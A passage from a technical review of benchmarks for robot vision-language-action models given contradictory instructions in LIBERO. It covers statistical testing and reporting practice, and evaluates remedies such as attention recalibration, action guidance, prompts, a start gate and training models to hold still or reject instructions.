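Loading the same LIBERO starting arrangement twice doesn't guarantee an identical scene. The simulator also places fixtures such as the cabinet and stove, and unless the tester seeds this step, they can shift by a few pixels in the image. Even a shift that small could decide whether the gripper catches a drawer handle. Jang and colleagues set this seed, gave the model the same random noise under every instruction, and ran both rollouts in each comparison on the same GPU, since different hardware can round numbers differently.

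Random noise affects some architectures more than others. OpenVLA-OFT calculates its movements directly, so the same images and instruction should produce the same movements each time. Flow-matching models such as π0.5 start from random numbers and may succeed with one draw and fail with another. Unless a tester uses the same random numbers for both rollouts in a pair, some of π0.5's pairs will differ by chance, while OpenVLA-OFT's mostly won't. Matching the numbers helps most at the beginning, because once the arm has moved differently in the two rollouts, the same numbers apply to different situations.

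Using the same noise for both instructions also doesn't show how much the result depends on that particular noise sample. When Jang and colleagues repeated a test with an empty instruction using four noise seeds, one GR00T checkpoint's task completion rate varied by 10.5 percentage points. A tester therefore needs to run both the valid and the contradictory instruction with each of several seeds.

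A step limit can make a slow rollout count as a failure. Suppose an arm normally needs 160 steps but takes 210 because the wording is unfamiliar. With a limit of 200 it fails, which raises the LGS, while with a limit of 300 it succeeds and the score is unchanged. Wang and colleagues varied the limit from 0.8 to 1.5 times the average time a person took. Success was much lower at the shortest limit, rose substantially between 1.0 and 1.1, and levelled off after 1.3. Their tasks were all feasible, but an arm that carries out the original task despite a contradictory instruction also needs enough time to finish. Recording the step at which each rollout succeeded lets a tester recalculate the score for any shorter limit.

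The simulator's version could also matter, since an update may change how objects slide or how the images look. Before testing contradictions, a tester should check that the model's success rate on normal instructions is close to the published one. A large difference means something needs fixing first, though a match doesn't prove that the setups are identical.

### Using each model as its own control

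Comparing a model with its own valid rollouts accounts for failures it would have had anyway, such as OpenVLA's in about one valid case in five. It also accounts for differences in settings, as long as the tester uses the same settings for both instructions. If a poor camera view lowers a model's score by five points under each instruction, subtracting one score from the other removes that effect.

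Subtracting success rates doesn't remove every effect of skill, because a model can only lose successes it had. UniVLA dropped by 24.6 points from a success rate of 84.1% on valid instructions, while OpenVLA-OFT dropped by 27.1 points from 98.3%. UniVLA's drop is smaller in points but larger as a share of its original successes, 29% compared with 28%. Neither measure is clearly right, and when they order two models differently, the models are too close to rank reliably.

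Testers also have to run the valid rollouts themselves. ICBench reports normal success rates for π0 of 96.8%, 98.8% and 95.8% on the three suites, exactly the same as LIBERO-CF. If two groups had each run 500 independent rollouts per suite and the true rates were about these values, all three would match by chance only about once in two thousand times. LIBERO-CF's normal scores for π0.5 are also identical to Physical Intelligence's published results on all four suites. Fang and colleagues therefore probably took their normal scores from published tables, and Zhang and colleagues may have done the same for π0. Shared code and seeds could also explain a match. But if ICBench's normal scores for π0 came from elsewhere, any difference between the two set-ups would affect its LGS for that model.

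Some measures, such as ConflictVLA-Bench's failure rate, keep only the pairs in which the valid rollout succeeded. This removes tasks the model can't do but introduces a bias, because some of the successes were lucky. Suppose a model always succeeds from 50 easy starts and succeeds 60% of the time from 50 hard ones. In the valid run it succeeds from all the easy starts and 30 of the hard ones, so the tester keeps 80. If the tester repeats the same instruction with new noise, the model should succeed from the 50 easy starts and about 18 of the hard ones, or 68 of 80, which is a failure rate of about 15%.

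The selection also leaves the models with different cases. OpenVLA keeps 78.7% of its pairs and VLA-JEPA 99.0%, and the pairs OpenVLA loses are probably harder than average. Keeping only the pairs that both models pass would give them the same cases, but would make the test easier. It would be better to run the valid instruction twice with different noise, select pairs by the first run, and use the second as the baseline. In the example, the baseline would be 85% instead of 100%. The tester should still report the drop over all pairs, which needs no selection.

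### How large a difference has to be

In ICBench's Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded in 97.4% of rollouts with the normal instruction and 96.2% when the object's colour was wrong, a difference of 1.2 points. Each rate comes from 500 rollouts. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and every rollout is independent, the standard error of their difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500 ]

The standard error here is 1.1 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.2 points, so the interval for the LGS is −1.0 to 3.4, which is consistent with no effect.

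By the same calculation, 21 of ICBench's 36 LGS values are clearly above zero, 14 are within their margins of error, and one is clearly below zero. That one is OpenVLA-OFT's −1.4 on the Object suite with both colours wrong. A contradiction probably doesn't improve the model's performance, and with 36 comparisons, one or two would be expected to fall outside their margins by chance even if no edit had any effect. Three of the 21 values clearly above zero exceed their margins by 0.2 points or less.

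This calculation assumes that 50 rollouts of one task are as informative as one rollout each of 50 tasks. That is reasonable if we only want to know how the model handles those ten edited instructions. If we want to know how it handles contradictions of that type in general, we also have to account for variation between tasks, which usually widens the interval.

For example, π0 lost 97 successes on the Goal suite when the spatial relation was wrong, an LGS of 19.4. The independent calculation gives a margin of 4.1 points. But the losses could have come from two edits that stopped the robot almost every time, while the other eight had no effect. In that case, a margin based on the variation between the ten tasks would be about 29 points, and even this large drop would be weak evidence about other false spatial relations. If every task had lost nine or ten successes, the evidence would be much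 stronger. Zhang and colleagues report only suite averages, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

Testing more instructions would solve this problem, but running more rollouts of the same ten wouldn't. ConflictVLA-Bench does better here, with 1,413 contradictory cases, each run from five starts. However, it compares the resulting 7,065 rollouts under the ordinary prompt with only 200 valid ones, five for each of forty tasks, so each valid result counts about 35 times. The drops for UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by only 2.5 points, and the 200 valid rollouts alone give that difference a margin of error of roughly five points. The 9.8-point gap between π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT is less likely to be noise.

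### Paired tests and resampling tasks

Matched pairs contain information that the two success rates leave out. Let b be the number of starts from which only the normal instruction succeeds and c the number from which only the contradictory one does. With 500 pairs,

LGS = 100 × (b − c) / 500

The 1.2-point drop above means that b − c is 6, but many values of b and c fit. If b is 6 and c is 0, every change is in the same direction. If b is 15 and c is 9, most of the changes cancel out. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way. That probability is about 3% for 6 and 0, and about 31% for 15 and 9. The same LGS can therefore be fairly good evidence of an effect or hardly any, and readers can't tell which from a table of success rates.

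Jang and colleagues used this test on the two GR00T checkpoints. From each start, they checked whether the robot completed another task when given the instruction for it, and whether it did so when given an empty instruction. With their own checkpoint, the robot completed the task only when instructed to from 179 starts, and only with the empty instruction from one. With Nvidia's, the counts were 183 and one. Both differences would remain under any reasonable choice of statistics.

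McNemar's test still treats the starts as independent, so it doesn't deal with variation between tasks. For that, Jang and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap. Applied to an LGS on a ten-task suite, it works like this:

1. Draw ten tasks at random from the original ten, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, draw starts at random in the same way, keeping the normal and contradictory rollouts from each start together.
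3. Calculate the LGS for this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The range will be wide if a drop comes mostly from one task, because some of the resampled sets will leave that task out and others will include it several times. In Jang and colleagues' tests with an empty instruction, the intervals for the completion rates are about 1.1 to 1.5 times as wide as those calculated for 200 independent rollouts. For their own GR00T checkpoint, which completed a task in 63.0% of rollouts, the interval is 54.0 to 71.5% instead of about 56 to 70%.

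They warn that these intervals may still be too narrow, because ten tasks are few to resample. A benchmark with several suites has more tasks to resample, but it should also report each suite's results separately, since models rely on the instruction much more in some suites than in others. If each task has several contradictions, the tester should resample them as a group, because they share the same objects and movements.

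### A reporting checklist

A contradiction result is much easier to compare with others if the tester reports the following:

- The checkpoint's repository and exact revision, and whether its fine-tuning used one suite or all four. A name alone may not last. The repository with the π0.5 checkpoint that Jang and colleagues used has already changed its name.
- The complete text that reached the model, including the template, and the cameras, image size, cropping and orientation.
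- The length of each action chunk, the number of movements carried out before the next model call, and the step limit.
- The starting arrangements, the seeds for fixtures and noise, and which of these the compared rollouts share.
- The versions of the simulator and model software, and the type of GPU.
- Results for the valid instruction, no instruction and a feasible twin of each contradiction, all from the same starts.
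- One line of data per rollout, with the task, start, seed, instruction, outcome and number of steps. Others can then calculate b and c, regroup the tasks or apply a shorter time limit.
- The drop for each task and each type of contradiction, with an interval that resamples tasks, and the number of comparisons made.

### Why the rankings disagree

Three models appear in ICBench, ConflictVLA-Bench and LIBERO-CF. In the first three rows of this table, a higher number would usually suggest that language has more influence, but in the last row a lower number would.

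| Result | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average LGS on ICBench (points) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Drop on ConflictVLA-Bench (points) | 35.5 | 17.3 | 27.1 |
| Feasible new task completed on LIBERO-CF (%) | 9.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 |
| Original task completed instead on LIBERO-CF (%) | 45.0 | 60.9 | 78.6 |

The three models rank in a different order in each of the first three rows. π0.5 is the best of the three at carrying out a feasible new instruction in a familiar scene, where OpenVLA-OFT almost always fails. Yet π0.5 has the smallest drop of all eight models on ConflictVLA-Bench, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes little use of language.

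Both results can be true because the tests require different things. A contradictory sentence often still names the original objects, so a model that uses those names but ignores the rest completes the original task, and its success rate doesn't drop. Connecting names with objects also helps the model when the instruction names a different object that the robot can fetch. π0.5 seems to have some of this ability. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the object's name usually affected where π0.5 moved the arm, while OpenVLA-OFT moved it according to the scene.

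OpenVLA-OFT's larger drop than π0.5 on ConflictVLA-Bench may reflect greater sensitivity to unfamiliar wording. The difference also depends on the type of contradiction. OpenVLA-OFT had a much larger drop than π0.5 for false spatial relations, a smaller one for physically impossible actions, and an almost equal one for missing objects. A benchmark with more impossible actions and fewer false relations could have given π0.5 the larger overall drop. Among all eight models, π0.5 had the smallest drop for self-contradictions and false relations, GR00T N1.7 for missing objects, and OpenVLA-OFT for impossible actions.

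The ranking of models can also depend on how the results are averaged. X-VLA, which Fang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, completed the new task in 13.8% of LIBERO-CF's rollouts when the four suites are weighted equally, slightly more than π0.5. But two suites have fifteen tasks and two have ten. When every task is weighted equally, π0.5 leads with 13.7% to X-VLA's 11.8%. About four in five of X-VLA's successes come from the suite of long tasks, so neither average describes it well.

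A single ranking of how well models use language would hide these differences. Developers could better identify what to fix if they had separate results for recognising an object's name, responding to a false detail, following a feasible change and holding still.

### Beyond models fine-tuned on LIBERO

These comparisons mostly cover checkpoints that developers fine-tuned on LIBERO, often with one task per scene. The same architecture might respond differently after training on many tasks per scene, but we can't estimate how differently from LIBERO contradiction scores.

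Some differences between models exist before LIBERO training. Zhang, Li and colleagues moved nine objects and measured how strongly the tokens for each object's name attended to its new position. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 are built, the attention followed the object. After general robot training, it still did in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST. After fine-tuning on the same LIBERO demonstrations, π0.5's attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average, while the other two stayed near the average. This suggests that π0.5's advantage in locating named objects doesn't come only from LIBERO training, although attention to an object doesn't guarantee that the arm will go to it.

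Real robots show related failures. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for only the apple, the robot often added the banana too. In another scene, the robot had been fine-tuned to pick up a cup, but the Rubik's cube and basketball beside it were new. When asked to pick up the new objects, it succeeded in five of ten attempts with the cube and six of ten with the basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, it went back to the familiar task. The model could follow some new instructions without demonstrations, but its usual task still interfered.

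These instructions were all feasible, and Fang and colleagues deliberately gave the robot many more demonstrations of one task than of the others. The results therefore show that the LIBERO problem can occur on a real arm under similar training, but do not show how common it is in robots with more varied training. The samples are also small, and with ten attempts, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points either way. ICBench does use contradictory instructions in its demonstration on a real arm, but reports no counts.

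Tests outside LIBERO often measure something other than LGS, so their results can't be added to a ranking based on it. RAMA's success rate covers the feasible tasks that follow a defective instruction. RoboAbstention includes closed models such as GPT-5.4 but tests only their answers in words, and a good refusal in words doesn't show that a separate movement model would hold still.

A tester can run a contradiction test on a model whose weights are private. They only need to supply images and instructions, receive the movements and record what happens to the objects. If they can't set the model's noise seed, they need to run several valid and contradictory rollouts from each starting state to estimate how much the results vary by chance. On a real robot, the tester also has to put the objects back by hand, and should randomize the order of the two types of instruction so that changes in lighting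 or gripper wear don't affect one type more than the other.

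## Using the benchmark to judge a remedy

Developers have proposed several ways to make VLAs respond better to instructions, and a contradiction benchmark seems a natural way to compare them. But a low success rate under contradiction isn't enough, since switching the robot off would bring it to zero. A good remedy has to meet three conditions:

- The robot completes the original task less often when the instruction contradicts the scene.
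- It completes valid tasks about as often as before.
- It does something more appropriate instead, such as holding still. Clumsier attempts at the same task don't count, and neither does greater sensitivity to odd wording.

To check invalid executions and valid tasks together, a tester needs four success rates. With ℓ for the original instruction and ℓ̃ for the contradictory one,

gain = [SR_after(ℓ) − SR_after(ℓ̃)] − [SR_before(ℓ) − SR_before(ℓ̃)]

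Each bracket is an LGS calculated from a single version of the model. Suppose a model succeeds in 95% of normal rollouts and 90% of contradictory ones. A useless remedy then makes the arm drop the bowl in a fifth of the rollouts that would have succeeded. The rates fall to 76% and 72%, so the LGS goes from 5 to 4 and the gain is −1. If the tester subtracted 72 from the old normal rate of 95, the LGS would appear to have risen to 23.

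The gain doesn't show what the robot did instead of the original task. To find that out, the tester also needs a feasible counterpart to each contradictory instruction and a record of the robot's movements.

### IGAR: giving the words more attention

Zhang and colleagues published ICBench together with a remedy, Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR). IGAR changes how the network processes its inputs while the robot runs and requires no training.

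When a token takes in information from other tokens, it divides its attention among them in shares that add up to 100%. The network does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a large share whatever they contain. Zhang and colleagues think that sinks among the image tokens draw attention away from the instruction, and that this causes linguistic blindness. IGAR has four steps:

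1. It looks for extreme values. Inside the network, each token is a long list of numbers. For each place in the list, IGAR divides the largest value across all tokens by the average, ignoring signs. It keeps up to five places where this ratio is above 3.
2. It labels a token as a sink if its value at any of those places is above 20, and separates image sinks from text sinks.
3. It selects heads. For each token that comes after the image tokens, a head qualifies if at least 1% of the attention goes to the image and image sinks receive no more than 40% of that part.
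4. In those heads, it multiplies the attention on text sinks by 0.6 and divides the freed attention among the other text tokens, in proportion to what they already had.

Suppose a token gives 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to a text sink, 5% to "white" and 15% to "bowl". IGAR takes 12 points from the sink. Afterwards the image still has 50%, the sink has 18%, "white" has 8% and "bowl" has 24%.

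The table gives success rates in per cent. The contradictory rates are averages over ICBench's four edits.

| Model | Suite | Contradictory, before | Contradictory, with IGAR | Normal, before | Normal, with IGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Spatial | 92.2 | 79.3 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| π0 | Object | 93.5 | 89.7 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| π0 | Goal | 84.8 | 42.3 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 97.0 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
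| π0.5 | Object | 92.8 | 90.2 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 93.0 | 90.4 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 95.7 | 87.8 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.4 | 85.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 96.2 | 64.8 | 98.0 | 98.2 |

The lowest rate is for π0 on Goal with a false spatial relation. It completed the original task in 36.4% of rollouts, down from 76.4% (200 fewer out of 500), and its normal success rate hardly changed. The gain is 39.8 points, and π0 gained slightly more on the other three Goal edits, from 41.8 to 44.0 points. π0.5 changed little, and with a false spatial relation it completed the original task slightly more often on all three suites.

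### Three problems with the IGAR results

IGAR's equations don't match Zhang and colleagues' explanation of it. They attribute the problem to the image taking attention from the words. But the equation for the freed attention counts only text sinks, so the image keeps its full share, as in the example above. The selection step even skips heads in which image sinks take most of the attention on the image.

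Zhang and colleagues also define a ratio for how much of the last layer's attention goes to text, and they treat a low value as a sign of the problem. IGAR doesn't directly change this ratio in the heads it treats. It could change the ratio indirectly, because it acts on the first sixteen layers and later layers build on their output. The paper doesn't report the ratio before and after treatment.

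The method could still work by moving attention to the words from text sinks, which often carry little meaning. But IGAR doesn't identify which word is false. In the example, it strengthens "bowl" by more points than "white", although "bowl" is the word that fits the scene.

The second problem is that Zhang and colleagues don't apply the attention method to π0. They instead use "a discrete contrastive formulation", which they describe in one sentence with two threshold values and no equations. They attribute this to π0's use of flow matching, but π0.5 also uses flow matching and receives the attention method. π0 has the largest improvements in the table, so these come from a procedure that readers can't reconstruct. The evidence for the attention method comes from OpenVLA-OFT, which improved clearly, and π0.5, which hardly improved.

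The third problem is in the scores. To calculate LGS with IGAR, Zhang and colleagues subtract the treated model's contradictory rate from the untreated model's normal rate. This makes little difference where the normal rate stayed the same, but π0.5's normal rate on Object fell by four points:

| π0.5 on Object | LGS before | LGS with IGAR, as reported | LGS with IGAR, from its own normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
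| V1, object's attribute | 2.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| V2, destination's attribute | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| V3, both attributes | 2.0 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| V4, spatial relation | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Average | 5.6 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

According to the reported figures, IGAR made π0.5 more responsive to language on this suite. The average LGS falls when the treated model is compared with itself.

### Did IGAR change what the robot tries to do?

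π0 and OpenVLA-OFT kept their normal success rates, so IGAR didn't make them clumsy in general. But it may have made them more sensitive to unfamiliar words. ICBench has no paraphrases or feasible twins, so its results can't rule this out. On Object, IGAR lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success under contradiction by 12.6 points, although this model does almost equally well there with no instruction. It seems unlikely that more attention to the words made it check the scene, and more plausible that the odd words began to disturb its movements.

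The effect was largest on Goal, where the instruction determines which of ten tasks the robot carries out. If IGAR gives the words more influence, the robot may carry out a different task. A robot told to put the wine bottle under the cabinet might put it on the rack, which would raise the LGS even though the robot hadn't refused the instruction. Checking all ten goal predicates would reveal such cases.

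The settings may also favour OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal suite. Zhang and colleagues varied three of them and chose the values that gave the highest LGS for that model and suite. Choosing the settings on some tasks and reporting results on others would be a fairer test.

They also tried IGAR on a real Franka arm running π0, whose task was to put a blue cube into an open drawer. With the normal instruction, the robot did this reliably with and without IGAR. When the instruction named an attribute that didn't exist or an impossible spatial relation, the robot without IGAR often put the cube in the drawer anyway. With IGAR, it hovered or closed its gripper on nothing.

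Zhang and colleagues call these "deserved failures" and conclude that the robot correctly detected the inconsistency. Hovering might support that, but an empty grasp suggests the arm was still trying to pick something up. Without counts, we can't tell which was more common. Because the test used π0, it also used the unexplained procedure and provides no real-robot evidence for the attention method.

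### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues change the model's output instead of its attention. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), calculates two chunks of actions from the same images, one with the instruction (a_cond) and one without (a_uncond). It then exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary model. Suppose the model would move the gripper 10 cm left without an instruction and 4 cm left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right, which isn't enough to change its direction. With ω = 1.5 the gripper moves 1 cm left, and with ω = 3 it moves 8 cm right. Fang and colleagues use 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends most on the scene, and 1.5 for the other models. Larger values give the instruction more influence but eventually make the movements less accurate.

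The movement without an instruction can come from the same model with the instruction removed, or from a separate model trained only on images and actions. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO-CF in per cent, first for the instructed task and then for the original task.

| Model | No guidance | Guidance from the same model | Guidance from a vision-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 / 78.6 | 0.9 / 76.3 | 2.1 / 41.0 |
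| π0 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 9.6 / 27.6 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 / 60.9 | 16.8 / 43.5 | 21.7 / 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 / 39.3 | 19.5 / 42.6 | 17.1 / 31.1 |

π0.5 improved most clearly. With a vision-only model, it completed the instructed task 8.5 points more often and the original one 24.7 points less often. OpenVLA-OFT is a warning for anyone using a contradiction benchmark. Its success on the original task fell by 37.6 points, the largest drop in the table, but it completed the new task in only 2.1% of rollouts. In more than half of the rollouts it completed neither. If the tester had counted only the original task, as ICBench does, OpenVLA-OFT would have seemed to benefit most.

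On a real arm with three identical cups, π0.5 went for the left cup when asked in three of ten attempts with guidance and two without. For the right cup, it did so in four with guidance and three without. Guidance didn't noticeably harm performance on the usual tasks. In the four scenes that tested objects and positions, the robot succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts with guidance and 34 without. Calculating each chunk took about 130 milliseconds with guidance instead of 80, and the separate model nearly doubled the memory needed.

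### Why better instruction-following isn't refusal

All the instructions in LIBERO-CF are feasible, so these results don't show how guidance would affect a robot given an impossible one. If the robot is told to put a white bowl on the plate but all the bowls are black, the words "bowl" and "plate" may still shift its movement towards a black bowl. Guidance would then make the robot more likely to put a black bowl on the plate.

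The formula could even interfere with a refusal. Suppose a model has learned to hold still when an instruction is impossible, so a_cond is zero, while the scene alone would make it move 10 cm towards the bowl. With ω = 1.5, the result is 10 + 1.5 × (0 − 10), or −5, and the arm moves 5 cm away from the bowl. With ω = 3, it moves 20 cm away. The arm gets a good LGS because it fails the original task, even though it isn't holding still. A system that uses both methods would have to check for a refusal and apply guidance only if there is none.

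Guidance also strengthens every effect of the instruction, including harmful ones. In π0.5, CAG amplifies the combined effect of two pathways. The grounding pathway helps the arm find the named object in the image, while the direct pathway often pulls the arm to where the object stood in training. Pathway-separated guidance would strengthen only the grounding pathway, to avoid amplifying that pull. Even that would mainly help when the named object is present, because the grounding pathway has no correct place to send the arm if the object is missing.

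### Asking the model to check first

Adding a sentence to the prompt is a much cheaper remedy. In ConflictVLA-Bench, Hou and colleagues ran every case with and without a text asking the model to check the task's premises and hold back if they conflict. If the text worked, the arm would approach the original object less, follow the normal path less closely and make weaker movements. The number of models that changed in the intended direction was:

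| Measure | Intended change | Models, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Target approach | Lower | 4 |
| Early path similarity | Lower | 3 |
| Whole-path similarity | Lower | 4 |
| Action suppression | Higher | 4 |

This is about what we'd expect if the text had no consistent effect. No model improved on all four measures. OpenVLA and π0-FAST completed fewer invalid tasks with the text, but they lost even more of their successes on valid tasks.

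Jang and colleagues tried adding a simpler text, "if no task is given do not move", before empty, neutral and nonsense instructions. None of their six checkpoints stayed still in any rollout. Nvidia's GR00T checkpoint, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 completed more unwanted tasks than they had without the text. It also interfered with normal instructions, most severely in SmolVLA, whose success rate fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

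A tester who recorded only contact could misread SmolVLA's response to an empty instruction. With the text, the arm touched nothing in 30.0% of rollouts, compared with 0.5% without it. But it moved at least 5 cm in every one of them, so the words changed where the arm went without stopping it.

Jang and colleagues tested only one wording, and another might do better. But prompts will probably help little, because the training demonstrations never included holding still as a response, so the words "do not move" are only an unfamiliar addition to the instruction.

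### Why prompts work better on planners

In RoboAbstention, Yeke and colleagues found that prompts made a large difference for planners, which describe in words what a robot should do and leave the movement to another system.

Without special prompts, the planners rarely abstained. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, abstaining on 39.0% of the 6,069 instructions, and Qwen 3.5 27B did worst, at 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. The models detected missing objects most often, in 41.3% of cases on average, but abstained in only 2.6% of cases where several objects matched the description. GPT-5.4 abstained less when Yeke and colleagues gave it more time to reason. Its most common mistake was picking one of several possible targets without asking.

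They then tried different prompts on a sample of 1,000 instructions. In one prompt, they told the model that it could abstain and when to do so. In another, they gave examples. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which each planner abstained.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Rules for abstaining | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Examples | 90.5 | 76.0 |
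| Both | 93.6 | 88.6 |

The right starting point for the 93.6% is 18.2%, because the 16.5% comes from the full set.

A planner can already write "there is no rubber duck here", so the prompt only has to make that reply more likely. A VLA like π0.5 outputs movements and has never had to refuse in training, so mentioning refusal in the prompt can't give it that ability.

Every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The improvement from prompting shows that prompts can make planners much more cautious, but a tester would need feasible instructions to find out whether the planners still accept those they should. GPT-5.4 Mini judged all the answers, including its own. Its judgments matched people's on 97.5% of a sample of 200, so judging errors probably don't explain such large differences, but they could affect small ones.

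A developer could use a planner to screen instructions before they reach a VLA. The combined system might refuse impossible requests well even if the VLA can't. To test it, we'd have to run the contradiction benchmark on the whole system and record what the arm does, because the planner could refuse an instruction in words and still pass it to the VLA.

Blocking only empty instructions would not be enough. Jang and colleagues calculated from their existing rollouts that, for π0.5, this would have prevented 188 unwanted task completions in 200 rollouts with an empty instruction. But it would not have blocked "do something" and "xxx", and the robot completed 180 and 173 tasks with those instructions.

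### A gate that compares two first movements

Jang and colleagues also built a gate that can prevent the robot from starting. At the beginning of a rollout, the model produces one chunk of actions for the given instruction and another for an empty instruction, using the same images and random noise. If the two chunks are nearly the same, the gate keeps the arm still for the whole rollout. Otherwise, the robot follows the instruction as usual. The threshold for similarity depends on how much the model's first chunk varies when only the noise changes.

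The gate uses the same comparison as CAG, but it determines whether the robot moves instead of changing how it moves. The table gives normal success rates and the percentage of rollouts in which the gate kept the arm still, shown as a range across empty, neutral and nonsense instructions.

| Checkpoint | Normal success, no remedy | Normal success, "do not move" text | Normal success, gate | Non-starts with the gate |
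|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, their own | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 98.5–100 |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 99.0–100 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 66.0–100 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 | 96.0–100 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 100 |

The gate worked well on five of the six checkpoints, but on π0.5 it held the arm still for 22.0% of normal instructions and let through 34.0% of the "xxx" rollouts. In most of the non-task rollouts that got through, the robot completed a task.

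They didn't test the gate on missing objects or impossible actions, and it probably wouldn't handle them well. It checks whether the instruction changes the first movement, which a contradictory instruction can do as easily as a valid one. For example, if the model would go to the stove without an instruction, but "put the white bowl on the plate" sends the arm towards a black bowl, the gate opens.

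The gate is also less suitable for scenes where the model can infer the task without the instruction. If the model makes the same movement with and without the instruction, the gate will keep the robot still even when the instruction is valid. The gate may also need a different threshold for a model such as OpenVLA-OFT, which uses no random noise. The normal variation would be zero, so even the smallest difference between the two chunks would open the gate.

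### Training a model to hold still

A more direct approach is to add examples of holding still to the training data. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a GR00T checkpoint on 200 demonstrations from the Goal suite. In about 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the target action to no movement. They trained three copies this way, with different random seeds, and one more on the same demonstrations without the replacements.

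Given empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, the three copies completed no tasks in a combined 1,800 rollouts and touched nothing in at least 98% of them. But only one copy reliably stayed within 5 cm of its starting position. The checkpoint trained without replacements completed a task in more than 60% of rollouts with these instructions. On normal instructions, the copies succeeded 91.5% to 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for that checkpoint.

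The training failed completely on instructions that named objects missing from the scene, such as "open the refrigerator door" or "turn on the television". All three copies moved in every rollout and completed one of the scene's tasks in 66 to 70% of them, compared with 63.5% for the checkpoint trained without replacements. A tester who used only empty and nonsense instructions would have concluded that the remedy nearly solved the problem.

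This is probably because the model could learn when to hold still from the text alone. Every instruction that looked like a task came with a demonstration, and every other instruction came with no movement. To learn to judge whether an instruction is feasible, the model would need examples in which the same sentence is valid in one scene and invalid in another. For example, "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" could come with a demonstration in scenes with ketchup and with no movement in scenes without it.

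Guidance also depends on what the model learns to do without an instruction. Fang and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 with the instruction randomly removed but the demonstrated movements kept, so it learned to do the scene's usual task without being told to. Even with guidance, this version completed the instructed task in only 3.7% of rollouts on CF-Spatial and did the original task in 86.5%. The ordinary model without guidance completed the instructed task in 24.4%.

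### Models trained to reject instructions

Some developers train a model to recognise and reject unsuitable instructions. In RationalVLA, Song and colleagues combine a large vision-language model with a smaller policy that controls the arm. The large model produces a rejection token if it rejects the instruction. Otherwise, it produces an action token and passes the policy internal values, which carry more detail than a written command.

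The training data pairs existing recordings from CALVIN with 14,253 defective instructions, so normal and defective instructions come with similar images. The model should agree to a normal instruction and act on it, but apologise and reject a defective one. This is an advantage over the hold-still training, because the defective instructions look like real tasks. But a model may still learn to reject particular words regardless of the image.

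Song and colleagues report that RationalVLA beat the other models on RAMA, with a success rate 14.5% higher on the last task of a chain and an average of 0.94 more tasks completed in a row. Rejecting feasible tasks would lower both scores, so the result is some evidence that RationalVLA doesn't refuse too much.

RationalVLA's lead on RAMA is weak evidence that the model rejects defective instructions well, because those instructions don't count towards the score. Song and colleagues also chose ones that wouldn't prevent the later tasks from starting properly. The later tasks use unfamiliar wording, so RationalVLA could have gained its lead by understanding paraphrases better. Running the same chains of tasks without the defective instruction would show how much of the lead remains.

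Hsieh and colleagues' method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), trains the model to reply with a clarification or correction before it acts. A tester therefore has to score the reply and the movement separately. A robot might correctly say that there is no white bowl and then fetch the black one without waiting for an answer.

For both methods, false rejections matter as much as correct ones. Suppose a model attempts the original task whenever it accepts a contradictory instruction, and completes 95% of the tasks it attempts. If it rejects 90% of contradictory instructions and 10% of valid ones, its success rate is 9.5% on contradictory instructions and 85.5% on valid ones, and its LGS is 76. If it rejects half of all instructions at random, both rates are 47.5% and its LGS is zero.

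The valid instructions in this test should include feasible ones worded like the contradictions. A model might accept every ordinary LIBERO instruction and still reject "put the bowl on the plate without moving the stove", because "without moving the stove" resembles the wording of the contradictions it was trained to refuse. The tester should also hold back whole types of contradiction from training. Jang and colleagues' copies completed no tasks even with neutral sentences they had never seen, but still failed on every missing object. A model trained to reject missing objects could fail in the same way when it is told to put one object under the other and both the bottle and the cabinet are present.
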